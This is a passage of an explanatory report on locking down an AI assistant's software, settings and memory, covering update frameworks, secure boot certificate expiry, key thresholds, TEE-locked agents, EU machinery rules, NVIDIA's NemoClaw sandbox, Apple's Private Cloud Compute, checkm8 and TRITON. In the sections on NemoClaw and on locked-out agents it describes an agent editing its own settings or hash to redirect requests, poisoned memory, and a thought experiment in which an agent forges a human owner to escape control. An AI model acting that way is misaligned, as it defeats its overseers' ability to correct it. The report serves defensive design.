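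4. Restart. The bootloader tries the new image a limited number of times.
5. Verify. A test program confirms that the runtime loads its instructions and can get its credentials, and only then marks the new image as good.
6. Fall back. If the test fails or never finishes, the bootloader returns to the old image.

| Step | Example of a failure | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | One of the key holders is on holiday | No release, or a signature error if someone publishes it anyway |
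| Check the version | The server receives an older list | A warning of a possible rollback attack |
| Check the date | The newest list has expired | A warning of a possible freeze attack |
| Check the file | The download is damaged | A hash error, while the old version keeps running |
| Install | The spare area is too small | A disk error, while the old version keeps running |
| Restart | The firmware rejects the new kernel | A few minutes' outage, then the old version again |
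| Verify | The key service does not recognise the new measurements | Mail works but refunds fail |
| Fall back | The version counter has already gone up, so the firmware refuses the old image too | The server stays down until someone repairs it |

Failures before the restart do little harm, because the assistant keeps running on the old version, but they can be hard to interpret. In a freeze attack, someone keeps sending the server old information to keep it from detecting updates. The server gives the same warning if an administrator forgot to renew the list or if its own clock is wrong. TUF reports the error and leaves the response to the operator.

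TUF also requires that the server be able to try again after a failed update. A flaw in tough, a library that implements TUF, broke this rule. According to Vulners' *CVE-2025-2888*, a client that encountered a rollback stored the wrong timestamp information and then refused its next update until someone cleared the stored copy.

Version checks can also block the owner's genuine updates. Suppose the genuine timestamp is at version 12, and someone who has stolen the timestamp key signs version 1,000,000. The server would then reject the genuine version 13 as too old. To recover under TUF, the firm replaces the stolen key, and the server then deletes its stored timestamp and snapshot information and starts again. A hardware counter can't go back down, so the firm should raise it only after the new release has passed its tests.

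Before the restart, the firm should give the verifier the new reference values and keep the old ones valid for as long as it may need to return to the old runtime. It should also back up the memory file, because the new runtime may convert the file to a format that the old one can't read. Correcting a single note doesn't require these steps and can go through the update broker.

### When a lock stops a healthy server

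A lock fails closed if it refuses access whenever a check doesn't succeed, whatever the reason. This is usually right for security, because a lock that failed open would let in anyone who could make the check break. The drawback is that a mistake in the check makes the lock refuse access, just as an attack would.

Recent Windows updates show how this happens. BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, can seal the disk key to the TPM's measurements. If the measurements at startup don't match the sealed ones, the machine asks for a recovery key, a long number that someone has to type in. Microsoft's *April 14, 2026—KB5082063(OS Build 26100.32690)* (2026) warned that some devices with Windows Server 2025 might ask for this key once, on the first restart after the update. The problem affected machines that were about to move to a newly signed boot program and whose administrator had tied the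 disk key to PCR 7 even though Windows reported that this binding wasn't possible.

Microsoft's fix in June stopped machines with that setting from installing the new boot program. They would start normally but miss the newest boot protections until an administrator changed the setting. The only sign of this was an entry in the system log.

Firmware can cause the same problem. Windows Latest's *Microsoft and OEMs couldn't fix all Secure Boot errors* (2026) reports that some HP firmware updates from April 2026 could corrupt the measurements in PCR 7, so that affected computers required the recovery key at every restart until they had finished changing certificates. Windows updates in October 2025 had also led to recovery prompts, mainly on Intel machines with a certain low-power mode, according to heise online's *Windows*.

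An office worker can phone the help desk for the recovery key and type it in. But the firm's server may restart overnight in a locked room, and the assistant would then be down until somebody arrived. The firm should therefore practise a recovery before it needs one. It should also keep the recovery key out of any mailbox the assistant can read, because the key opens the disk whatever the measurements are, and leaving it there would undo the sealing.

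### The secure boot certificates that expired in 2026

A certificate links a public key to its owner and has an expiry date. Most PCs and many servers trust certificates that Microsoft issued for secure boot in 2011. Microsoft (2026) gave the expiry dates as 24 June 2026 for the certificate that authorises changes to the trusted lists, 27 June for the one used to verify Linux's shim, and 19 October for the one used to verify Windows' own boot program.

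Machines without the replacement certificates would still start after those dates, and software that Microsoft had already signed would keep working, except on machines with faulty firmware. This is because the secure boot standard expects firmware to ignore expiry dates when it checks a signature (Debian Wiki, 2026).

The expiry ended the ability to sign anything new with the old keys. Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) said that devices without the 2023 certificates would still start and get ordinary updates, but would no longer get fixes for the boot programs or additions to the deny list. It advised owners to install the new certificates, along with any firmware update the manufacturer required, and warned them not to turn off secure boot as a workaround. In late October, after the last expiry date, Maldonado (2026) reported in *Los certificados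 Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente* that machines without the new certificates were still starting but had stopped receiving boot patches.

So the expiry didn't stop machines from booting, and the prompts for recovery keys came from the work of replacing the certificates. Accepting some risk here is reasonable, because refusing an expired boot program would stop the machine, whereas refusing an expired update leaves the old version running. The drawback is that an old, flawed boot program can still run until someone adds it to the deny list, and a machine without the new certificates can't receive those additions.

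Linux distributions prepared for the certificate change by putting two signatures on shim. Red Hat's *Secure Boot Certificate Changes in 2026* says the company's 10 June version of shim starts on any machine that has the old certificate, the new one or both. But when shim next needs a security fix, Microsoft won't be able to sign the fixed version with the old key, so a server that has only the old certificate won't start it. Some new computers trust only the new certificates, so they reject older Linux software.

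The Debian Wiki attributes the problem to late planning. Its rule of thumb is that an issuer should start replacing a certificate halfway through its life, which in this case was the end of 2018. Microsoft created the new keys in 2023 and began signing shim with them in October 2025, eight months before the old certificate expired.

Some owners couldn't install the new certificates even when they tried. Microsoft (2026) explains that only a PC's manufacturer can authorise changes at the root of secure boot, and some manufacturers no longer support older models. Microsoft's *Known issues and resolutions for Secure Boot certificates updates* (2026) describes updates that failed on virtual machines running on its Hyper-V system, with the message "The media is write protected". To fix this, administrators had to update both the virtual machine and its host, so a firm that rents its server may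 depend on the provider to update the host.

The firm can check its server in a minute with mokutil, a Linux tool that lists the certificates the firmware trusts. If the 2023 certificate is missing, the firm should plan to add it before the next shim update requires it. Adding the certificate changes the list that PCR 7 covers, so the firm needs to reseal any secret sealed to that register at the same time.

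Microsoft's *Prepare for Windows Update certificate rotation in 2027* (2026) gives the next expiry dates, 17 May and 19 June 2027, for certificates that let Windows devices confirm they are talking to Microsoft's update servers. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Windows PCs missing key updates could lose security fixes in 2027* that unprepared machines could stop receiving security fixes. This could be harder to repair, because those machines may no longer be able to reach the service that normally delivers new certificates.

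### Choosing who holds the key

The firm has to choose who holds the key that signs changes to the assistant's runtime, settings and instructions. That person can change the assistant regardless of the other locks, and if the key is lost, nobody can change the assistant.

The simplest choice is for the firm's owner to keep the only key. The owner can then fix an urgent flaw at once, but anyone who steals the key can compromise the assistant, and losing the key makes updates impossible.

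A threshold reduces both risks. If any k of n keys are enough to sign, the system survives the loss of n − k keys and the theft of k − 1. Suppose that each key has a 2% chance of being lost in a year and a 2% chance of being stolen, and that these events are independent.

| Arrangement | Chance of being locked out in a year | Chance that a thief can sign |
|---|---|---|
| One key | 2% | 2% |
| Two keys, both needed | 4% | 0.04% |
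| Three keys, any two needed | 0.12% | 0.12% |

The percentages are invented, but they show why two keys without a spare are a poor choice for a small firm. Requiring two of three keys is better on both counts than using a single key. Keeping the keys independent matters more than how many there are, because one burglary can take all three from the same safe. A threshold would also have helped against a change like the one to Grok's prompt, provided the second person read the change before signing it.

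The payment company could hold one of the keys. If raising the refund limit required its signature as well as the firm's, the payment company wouldn't have to trust the firm's staff alone. But the firm would then have to wait for the payment company whenever it wanted to change the limit, so this key should cover only the refund settings.

When the maker holds the key, the firm gets updates from people who know the software and is protected from its own employees. But the maker's key can leak, and in the PKfail case one leaked key exposed hundreds of computer models. The maker may also go out of business or stop supporting the product, which leaves a locked device on its last release. Owners who use only their own secure boot keys didn't have to worry about the 2026 expiry dates of Microsoft's certificates, but they do have to replace their own keys.

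A public log is an append-only list of releases that anyone can copy. It doesn't control who may sign a release, but the server installs one only with proof that it is in the log. If the log is a hash tree, that proof takes about 20 hashes for a million entries. A thief who steals the signing key can still publish a malicious release, but can't send it secretly to one customer. This helps only if someone reads the log. The firm would probably publish only the hash of its instruction file, since the file contains business rules, so outsiders could see when the instructions changed but not what changed.

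| Who can approve a change | Whom this keeps out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The operator alone | Outsiders and the agent | One theft or one dishonest person is enough |
| Two people out of three | Any one of them acting alone | The second approval can become a formality |
| The maker | The operator's own staff | A leak or the end of support affects every customer |
| Any of these, with a public log | Nobody, but it prevents secret releases | Somebody has to watch the log |
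| Nobody | Everyone, including the maker | Nobody can correct a mistake |

### Agents whose makers locked themselves out

A few developers have tried the last option. Members of Nous Research, an AI company, and Flashbots, which researches the Ethereum blockchain, released an agent called TEE_HEE. Nous Research's list of releases dates it to 29 October 2024. The agent posted on X every 30 minutes from an account whose password the developers didn't know.

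Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* explains how the developers gave up control of the X account. The agent's program ran in a TEE on an Intel processor. The developers gave it the password to an email account, and the program confirmed that the account had no recovery options, then changed the password to one it had generated. It did the same with the X account, linked that account to the email address, and removed any phone number, connected apps and open sessions. The TEE immediately produced a signed report containing the X account's name. Anyone could compare the measurements in the report with the published code, which had no command for revealing the password early.

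The lock was set to end seven days after launch, when the program would print the credentials in a log so that an administrator could recover the account or pass it on. During that week, the developers couldn't post as the agent or change its code, but they could switch off the machine at any time.

When someone says an AI runs a popular account, followers can't tell whether that person writes some of the posts. The experiment was meant to address this doubt, and the TEE's report made it much harder for the developers to interfere secretly. *TEE-enabled Social Games*, about a Flashbots experiment with a magic show on social media, gives a more practical reason for the same kind of lock. The show needed to post once from each participant's account, but X's permission system gave it much broader access. Inside a TEE, the app could prove that its owner couldn't keep that access and misuse it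 later.

But the proof did not cover TEE_HEE's language model, which ran outside the TEE. The developers said they were trusting OpenRouter, the service that passed on the agent's requests, to run the model faithfully. Someone at OpenRouter, or at the company running the model, could have changed the agent's words without changing any of the measurements. After TEE.fail, an outsider would also want to know who had physical access to the processor.

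Such a lock also keeps out the people who would fix the agent. If an attacker poisons its memory, or someone finds a flaw in its runtime, nobody can install a correction. Hu and Fangting (2026) make this argument against such locks in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, which is partly design fiction. They start from agents that earn money on a blockchain and pay for their own computing. Such an agent could keep running after its owner died or lost the keys. Nobody would then notice if its behaviour drifted, and the market would keep rewarding whatever behaviour was profitable.

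Their real example is Spore.fun, which also started in 2024. Its agents use TEEs, hold their own wallets, issue tokens to pay their costs and create successors. Some lines died out and others survived, and the agents' outlooks diverged after exposure to social media alone. Their behaviour therefore changed even though the lock kept every human from editing them.

Hu and Fangting then imagine a rule that every such agent must have a human owner and a named heir, and look for ways around it. Someone could forge the owner's death to steal the agent. In the last of the thought experiment's six stages, the agent invents a human owner, buys identity documents and hires people to pass the checks, and inherits itself. The thought experiment can't show how likely any of this is, but it suggests that keeping a working key from the start is easier than recovering control afterwards. Without a working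 key, Hu and Fangting expect control to move to outside services, such as currency issuers that can freeze an agent's money.

How soon this will matter is uncertain. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in *Self-Sovereign Agent* that agents could soon support themselves without human help.

Separating the power to stop an agent from the power to change it would resolve much of the disagreement. TEE_HEE's developers could shut it down, and this didn't weaken the proof that they weren't writing its posts. The measured code could include a stop command that several named people can use, and outsiders could check that the command does nothing else. The firm could let any one employee halt its assistant but require two signatures to alter it. A prankster could then shut the assistant down, but that would do less damage than raising its refund limit.

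Stopping an agent doesn't repair it, so someone still needs a way to change it. If outsiders mainly fear secret changes, the agent could accept only changes announced in a public log a week earlier. Users who disliked a change would have time to leave, but an attacker would also have a week to exploit any flaw the announcement revealed.

### What EU law will require of machines that learn

The law will settle part of this for some machines. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) sets safety requirements for machinery, including machines with "self-evolving behaviour". *Understand the new Essential Health and Safety Requirements under the Machinery Regulation* gives its date of application as 20 January 2027. IBF Solutions explains that in July 2023 the EU corrected several dates in the original text that were six days too early.

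The Regulation doesn't cover an assistant that only answers mail and issues refunds. If the firm connected the assistant to a packing robot, the robot's control system would have to meet the requirements. The Regulation doesn't prescribe any of the mechanisms in earlier sections, but the right-hand column below lists ways they could help.

| Requirement | Possible mechanism |
|---|---|
| Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, including while it is learning | Safety limits in a locked file or a separate controller |
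| A self-evolving control system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space | A fixed program that checks every movement |
| The machine must collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration | Measurements and an append-only log |
| A log of interventions and of safety software versions must remain available for five years after each upload | Write-once storage with a five-year lock |
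| Self-evolving systems must record data on safety-related decisions and keep it for one year | The same, with a shorter lock |
| It must be possible at all times to correct a self-evolving machine so that it stays safe | An update key that somebody can use |

The first requirement doesn't forbid learning. The robot could learn to pack boxes faster, as long as it couldn't raise the speed limit that protects the people next to it. The firm's assistant needs a similar rule for its refund limit.

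According to a European Parliament summary, an independent body must assess safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour. The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so people could dispute whether it covers a model that stopped learning before the machine went on sale. A certificate from a recognised EU cybersecurity scheme will count as evidence that a machine meets the rules on corruption and control systems, according to Compliance & Risks' *New EU Machinery Regulation Faces Implications of Emerging Technologies and Digital Transformation*. iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery* (2026) lists a draft of a more detailed standard on protection against corruption, and the draft covers these logs.

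The last requirement in the table is the hardest to meet with a lock that nobody can open. A maker could seal a robot's software as tightly as TEE_HEE's developers sealed theirs, but would still need to be able to correct the software on the first day, without waiting a week for the key.

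## What systems in use show

A firm that wanted to lock down its assistant today would probably start with someone else's software. The closest match is NemoClaw, NVIDIA's packaging of OpenClaw, which confines the agent with kernel locks and keeps its credentials elsewhere. Phones, Chromebooks, Apple's AI servers and the safety controllers in chemical plants do other jobs, but they rely on hardware locks, two of which have failed in instructive ways.

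### What NemoClaw keeps out of the agent's reach

NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs the agent in a sandbox, and another NVIDIA program, OpenShell, enforces most of the limits. NVIDIA (2026) released NemoClaw as an early preview on 16 March 2026 and describes it as alpha software that isn't ready for production, so its defaults may change again.

NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs* separates the limits that can change while the agent runs from those that can't. NemoClaw fixes the Landlock file rules and the limits on processes when it creates the sandbox, and the operator must create a new sandbox to change them. The file rules keep the agent from replacing system programs and libraries. The operator can change the network policy at any time, but the agent can't edit it because it is outside the sandbox.

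The agent's connections pass through OpenShell's gateway, which is also outside the sandbox. The gateway blocks any destination the operator hasn't listed and asks the operator whether to approve it. An approved destination stays open until the operator destroys the sandbox, so a hurried approval can last for months. A rule can also name the program that may use a destination. OpenShell gets the program's identity from the kernel and hashes the program on first use, so if someone later replaces the program, it loses access immediately. But a rule that names the Python interpreter gives access to every script it runs.

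For tools that use MCP, a common protocol for connecting agents to services, the rules can match the name of a tool or parameter. NVIDIA doesn't describe rules that compare amounts, so the firm would still want the payment company to enforce the 50-euro refund limit.

The model provider's credentials also stay outside the sandbox. When the agent has to present a key, it has only a placeholder. OpenShell replaces the placeholder with the real key as a permitted request leaves, much as Kodathala's broker does.

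None of these locks is in hardware. Landlock is part of the kernel and the gateway is an ordinary program, so anyone with root on the host can change the rules. The firm could make this harder by running NemoClaw on a server with secure boot and a read-only system image, but it would have to set up both itself.

According to NVIDIA's *Sandbox Image Hardening*, in May 2026 NemoClaw silently skipped the Landlock file rules on kernels that didn't support them, leaving only ordinary file permissions. Landlock needs Linux 5.13 or later. Most Linux servers should be unaffected, because Ubuntu 22.04, the oldest version NVIDIA supports, includes Landlock. On a Mac or Windows machine, the sandbox runs in a Linux virtual machine, and the administrator has to check that machine's kernel. OpenShell has a strict mode that stops if Landlock is unavailable, but NVIDIA's *Understand Filesystem Controls*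 still listed the lenient mode as NemoClaw's default in August.

### Who may write to the settings folder

OpenClaw's folder in the sandbox holds its settings file, plugins, skills and hooks (code that runs on certain events). So an agent that can write there can change some of the code its runtime loads, even though the system programs are read-only.

Early contributors wanted to lock this folder. In March 2026, BenediktSchackenberg (2026) proposed moving the settings file out of the agent's writable area, as a second barrier in case the agent got around file permissions. On 30 March, *fix(sandbox): restrict /sandbox to read-only via Landlock* (prekshivyas, 2026) proposed making the agent's whole home folder read-only, with immutable settings and a separate folder for files the agent had to change.

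The kernel's write limits were difficult to apply because everyday tools such as package installers, git and the Python console write small files to the home folder. The proposal redirected these files to a temporary folder. A reviewer warned that the kernel would block any writes the proposal had missed, and asked for a test with a real agent session before the change went in.

NVIDIA ended up with the opposite default. According to its *Security Best Practices*, by release 0.0.34 the folder started out writable so that the agent could manage its own settings and install skills. That release came within about two months of the first preview, since release 0.0.45 was already out by 20 May.

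NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Best Practices*, from May, warns that an agent with a writable folder could redirect its model requests to an attacker's server. The sandbox image included a hash of the settings file, but the agent's account owned the hash too, so an agent that edited the settings could also replace the hash. NVIDIA called the hash "not a tamper-proof trust anchor" in this state, and NemoClaw didn't enforce it at start-up. If root owned the hash and the agent couldn't write to it, NemoClaw refused to start with settings that didn't match.

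The network policy limits some of the damage, because the gateway would block connections to an attacker's server that the operator hadn't listed. It can't protect settings that take effect inside the sandbox, such as OpenClaw's own rules about tools.

On 12 June, two NVIDIA pages described a stricter setup. *What's the safest way to run a self-evolving AI coding agent* (2026) calls the same folder immutable and hash-verified. *What's the difference between running OpenClaw with the stock OpenShell community sandbox* (2026) adds that the home folder is read-only and that the agent writes to a separate data folder. These pages probably describe the design proposed on 30 March, since their details match it and the documentation from both May and August gives a writable default.

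An operator who read only those pages could have left an assistant's settings open while believing that NVIDIA had locked them. The May documentation wasn't consistent either. NVIDIA's *Runtime Controls and Sandbox Mutability* says in one place that NemoClaw locks the settings file when it creates the sandbox, and in another that the file is normally editable. The firm can check by opening a shell under the agent's account in a test sandbox and trying to change the file.

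NVIDIA has since stopped treating the folder as something to protect. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* say that release 0.0.127 returned control of plugins and packages to the agent's own software. As of release 0.0.130, which includes a September version of OpenClaw, OpenClaw owns its settings file after the first launch. NVIDIA's current hardening guide still calls the writable default intentional. The overview of controls lists relying on the agent's settings as a common mistake and tells operators to use OpenShell's policy and credential handling instead. It also advises them to watch for changes to the settings and to recreate the sandbox from trusted files if they suspect an attack.

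This position makes sense for an agent that is meant to rewrite itself, because the operator can still limit what any version of it can reach. It is less useful to the firm, because the assistant's notes and instructions stay exposed.

One protection has become weaker since May, when OpenClaw's server process could run under a different account from the agent. NVIDIA warned that if the two shared an account, the agent could kill the server and restart it with altered settings. They now share one in the standard arrangement. NVIDIA says its health checks then show that a service is answering, but not that it is the genuine process.

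### An optional lock that stops the agent learning

Release 0.0.34 also offered an optional lock, which the operator turned on with the command "shields up". The lock made root the owner of the sensitive files, removed the agent's permission to write to them and set the immutable flag where possible. Only someone on the host could turn the lock on or off, so a hijacked agent inside the sandbox could not turn it off.

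By August, the lock covered the agent's memory, workspace, skills, plugins and scheduled jobs. NemoClaw also replaced each protected file with a fresh copy, so that a program with the old file still open couldn't change the new one. It could store hashes of the locked files on the host, so that a later check would find an edit even if someone with root had made it and then restored the file's permissions. But the hashes couldn't show whether a file was sound when it was locked.

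With this lock on, the firm's assistant couldn't save the note that Hartley pays by invoice. NVIDIA left session records writable so that the chat interface would keep working, but locked the folders for lasting memory. The firm would have to choose between an assistant that learns and one whose memory an attacker can't change. Chen and colleagues found a similar tradeoff with the file locks they tested.

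Operators had to turn the lock off for maintenance. Unless they set a time limit, it stayed off until someone turned it back on, and the default network policy was permissive while it was off. With a time limit, a background process on the host restored the lock. If a reboot killed that process before it restored the lock, the operator would find out only from the next status check. NVIDIA was still maintaining the lock in July, but the current overview doesn't mention it, so the firm should confirm that it still exists before relying on it.

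Some network rules also became looser to keep ordinary tools working. At release 0.0.34, the rule for npm, a large library of JavaScript packages, allowed only read requests, so the agent couldn't publish anything there. By May, the gateway let npm traffic through without inspecting it, because the inspected connection didn't work with a newer version of Node.js, the program that runs these packages. The standard set-up now includes the npm rule and rules for several other package sites. The optional Personal tier opens the two main web ports to almost any address, and NVIDIA recommends it only when the user trusts all the prompts and data.

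The firm's assistant has no reason to install packages, so the firm should choose the Restricted tier. The firm should also keep its own backups on another machine. Since release 0.0.131, rebuilding a sandbox copies the agent's complete home folder and workspace into the new one. NemoClaw checks the copy for credentials and damage, but the false note about Mercers would pass both checks. After an attack, the firm would need to create a new sandbox and restore a backup made before the note appeared.

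### An AI service that keeps nothing

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 for requests that need a larger model than a phone or laptop can run. The servers use Apple's own chips, which check each stage of start-up and run only software that Apple has signed. Apple says this software has no remote login or debugging tools for administrators. For monitoring, the servers can send out only certain kinds of logs and measurements, which Apple reviews in advance. Apple's staff therefore have no ordinary way to read a request or change the program while it runs.

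Before a phone sends a request to Apple's servers, it gets signed measurements of their software from a group of them and looks for those measurements in a public, append-only log of software releases. It then encrypts the request so that only those servers can read it. Apple publishes the software for researchers to examine, and in October 2024 it offered up to $1 million for certain remote attacks on the service.

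The server deletes each request after answering it. Each time it starts, it also encrypts its data disk with a new key that it never saves, so a restart makes any leftover data unreadable.

An administrator at the firm could delete the attestation check on the refund credential, but an administrator at Apple's data centre can't turn off the check on its servers, because each phone does the checking itself. Apple can change the servers' software by signing a new release, but phones will use servers running that release only if it is in the log. Users still have to trust Apple a great deal, because it makes the servers, their chips and the phones that check them.

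In January 2026, Apple and Google said that Apple's next models would build on Google's Gemini, and that Apple's AI features would continue to run on Apple devices and Private Cloud Compute.

Private Cloud Compute protects its software from administrators partly by keeping no user data that could influence later requests. In 2025, Meta described a similar service for WhatsApp that also keeps no messages after a session ends. As designed, neither service gives an agent a place to store lasting notes. An assistant could keep its notes on the user's phone and send the relevant ones with each request. The phone could then verify the program that reads the notes, but not whether the notes were true.

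### Phones and Chromebooks

Like the read-only system described for the firm's server, Android's verified boot uses dm-verity and keeps the lowest acceptable version number in protected storage.

On phones that allow it, the owner can unlock the bootloader and install other software. Unlocking requires confirmation on the phone itself and erases the user's data, so a thief who unlocks a stolen phone doesn't get the owner's messages. The phone then shows a warning at every start, which reminds the owner that the lock is off.

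A Chromebook starts from firmware in the part of its flash chip that the write-protect pin guards. That firmware checks a second, updatable part, which checks the kernel. The machine keeps two copies of the updatable firmware and of the system. If neither copy is usable, the protected firmware can start a recovery from a USB stick containing Google-signed software.

Chromebooks also have a developer mode, which lets the owner run a modified system. Turning it on requires someone at the keyboard and erases local data, and the machine then shows a warning each time it starts. A school or company that manages its Chromebooks can forbid developer mode.

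The firm can get part of this effect on its server by sealing the disk key to PCR 7, the TPM register that records the secure boot state. If someone then turned off secure boot, the altered system couldn't read the data without the recovery key, though the data would still be on the disk.

On both kinds of device, the checks end with the operating system, so they don't cover apps' data. An assistant's notes on an Android phone still have some protection, because each app normally has its own account and can't edit another app's data.

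### A flaw in code that nobody can change

In September 2019, a researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, an attack that exploits a flaw in the read-only code that runs first when an iPhone starts. The flaw affected Apple's chips from the A5 to the A11, which were in models from the iPhone 4S to the iPhone X. Someone with the phone and a cable could use it to run their own software during start-up, despite the signature checks. Because the code is read-only, Apple couldn't fix phones it had already sold. The A12 and later chips don't have the flaw.

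The flaw was in the code that receives software through the USB port so that people can restore a phone that won't start. The recent Windows updates showed why recovery features are useful, but putting one in permanent code increases the chance of a mistake that can't be fixed.

In 2018, Apple fixed the same mistake in a later stage of start-up that it could update, and axi0mX found the flaw in the code that can't change by studying that fix. A maker in this position must either leave a known flaw in the updatable code or fix it and show attackers where to look in the permanent code.

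The checkm8 attack required a cable and someone to put the phone into its recovery mode, so a hijacked app couldn't use it. The attacker's changes to the start-up disappeared at the next restart, so the attacker had to repeat the attack each time. On models with a separate security processor, which protects the encryption keys, the attack alone didn't unlock the owner's data.

But Apple had reused the design in the T2, a security chip in many Intel-based Macs that helps check the start-up of the whole computer. In 2020, researchers showed that the T2 had the same flaw, and Apple couldn't replace the permanent code in those chips either.

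### A key left in the wrong position

Chemical plants and refineries use safety controllers, separate from the main control system, to shut down a process when, for example, the pressure gets too high. In 2017, attackers put malware called TRITON on the Triconex safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. They had first reached, through the plant's network, a computer that engineers used to program the controllers.

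Each controller has a physical key switch. With the key in the "run" position, the controller is supposed to reject new programs from the network, and in the "program" position it accepts them. Schneider Electric, which makes the controllers, said the key was in the "program" position at the time of the attack. Engineers need this setting to update a controller, and leaving the key there saves them a trip to the cabinet before the next update.

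In August 2017, the attackers made an error that caused a check between a controller's redundant processors to fail, and the controllers shut down the plant as designed. Investigators then found the malware. If the attackers had avoided that error, they might have been able to disable the plant's protection without anyone noticing until it was needed.

US government analysts found that once the malware was inside a controller, it could continue to read and change it even with the key turned back to the "run" position. The controller relied on its firmware to enforce the switch setting, and the malware had altered that firmware in memory. A Chromebook's write-protect pin is stronger in this respect because the flash chip itself blocks the write. When a maker advertises a physical switch, the firm should ask the maker whether the switch acts on the storage or only sends a signal to software.

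After the attack, Schneider Electric advised customers to leave the key in the "program" position only while changing a program, and to show operators an alarm whenever it was there.

### The systems compared

| System | What the lock covers | What enforces it | Who can open it | How a failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NemoClaw, current default | System files, network access and provider credentials, but not the agent's memory or settings | The Linux kernel and a gateway program | Root on the host | Blocked connections reach the operator, but altered settings show only if someone checks |
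| Private Cloud Compute | The servers' software; no user data stays on the servers | Apple's chips and the phones that check them | Apple, through a publicly logged release | Phones refuse to send requests |
| Android phones | The operating system, but not apps' data | Permanent start-up code, signatures and dm-verity | The owner, on models that allow it, at the cost of the data | A warning at start-up, or a phone that doesn't start |
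| Chromebooks | The first firmware and the operating system, but not users' data | Write-protected flash, signatures and dm-verity | Someone at the machine, unless an administrator forbids it | A warning or a recovery screen |
| Triconex controllers in 2017 | The safety program | Firmware that obeys a key switch | Whoever has the key, and then anyone on the network | An alarm, if the plant has set one up |

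NemoClaw's folder was left writable, and the key at the Saudi plant was left in the position that allows changes, so nobody had to defeat the protection in either case. Ordinary work required turning the protection off, and leaving it off was easier than turning it off each time. The firm will be tempted to do the same whenever somebody edits the assistant's instructions.

Phones and Chromebooks handle this better because being unlocked has drawbacks and stays visible. The firm could have its server relock the settings at every start, which would avoid the problem with NemoClaw's timer. A second machine could send a daily reminder while the lock is off. It should be separate from the assistant's own server because an attacker who opened the lock could also silence reminders sent from there.

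Correct settings don't help against a permanent flaw like checkm8. This is another reason to have outside companies enforce some limits, such as the payment company's own limit on refunds.

None of these systems uses hardware to stop an agent from rewriting its own memory. NemoClaw's optional lock covered memory, but the kernel enforced it. The experiments described earlier didn't use hardware this way either. Nous Research and Flashbots used a TEE to keep the developers out of their agent's accounts, and Proof-of-Guardrail measured the wrapper around an agent but not the agent's files. Some company may have built such a lock without publishing it. With published parts, the firm could at best assemble an update broker on protected hardware, which would still need a way to check whether the note about Mercers was true.
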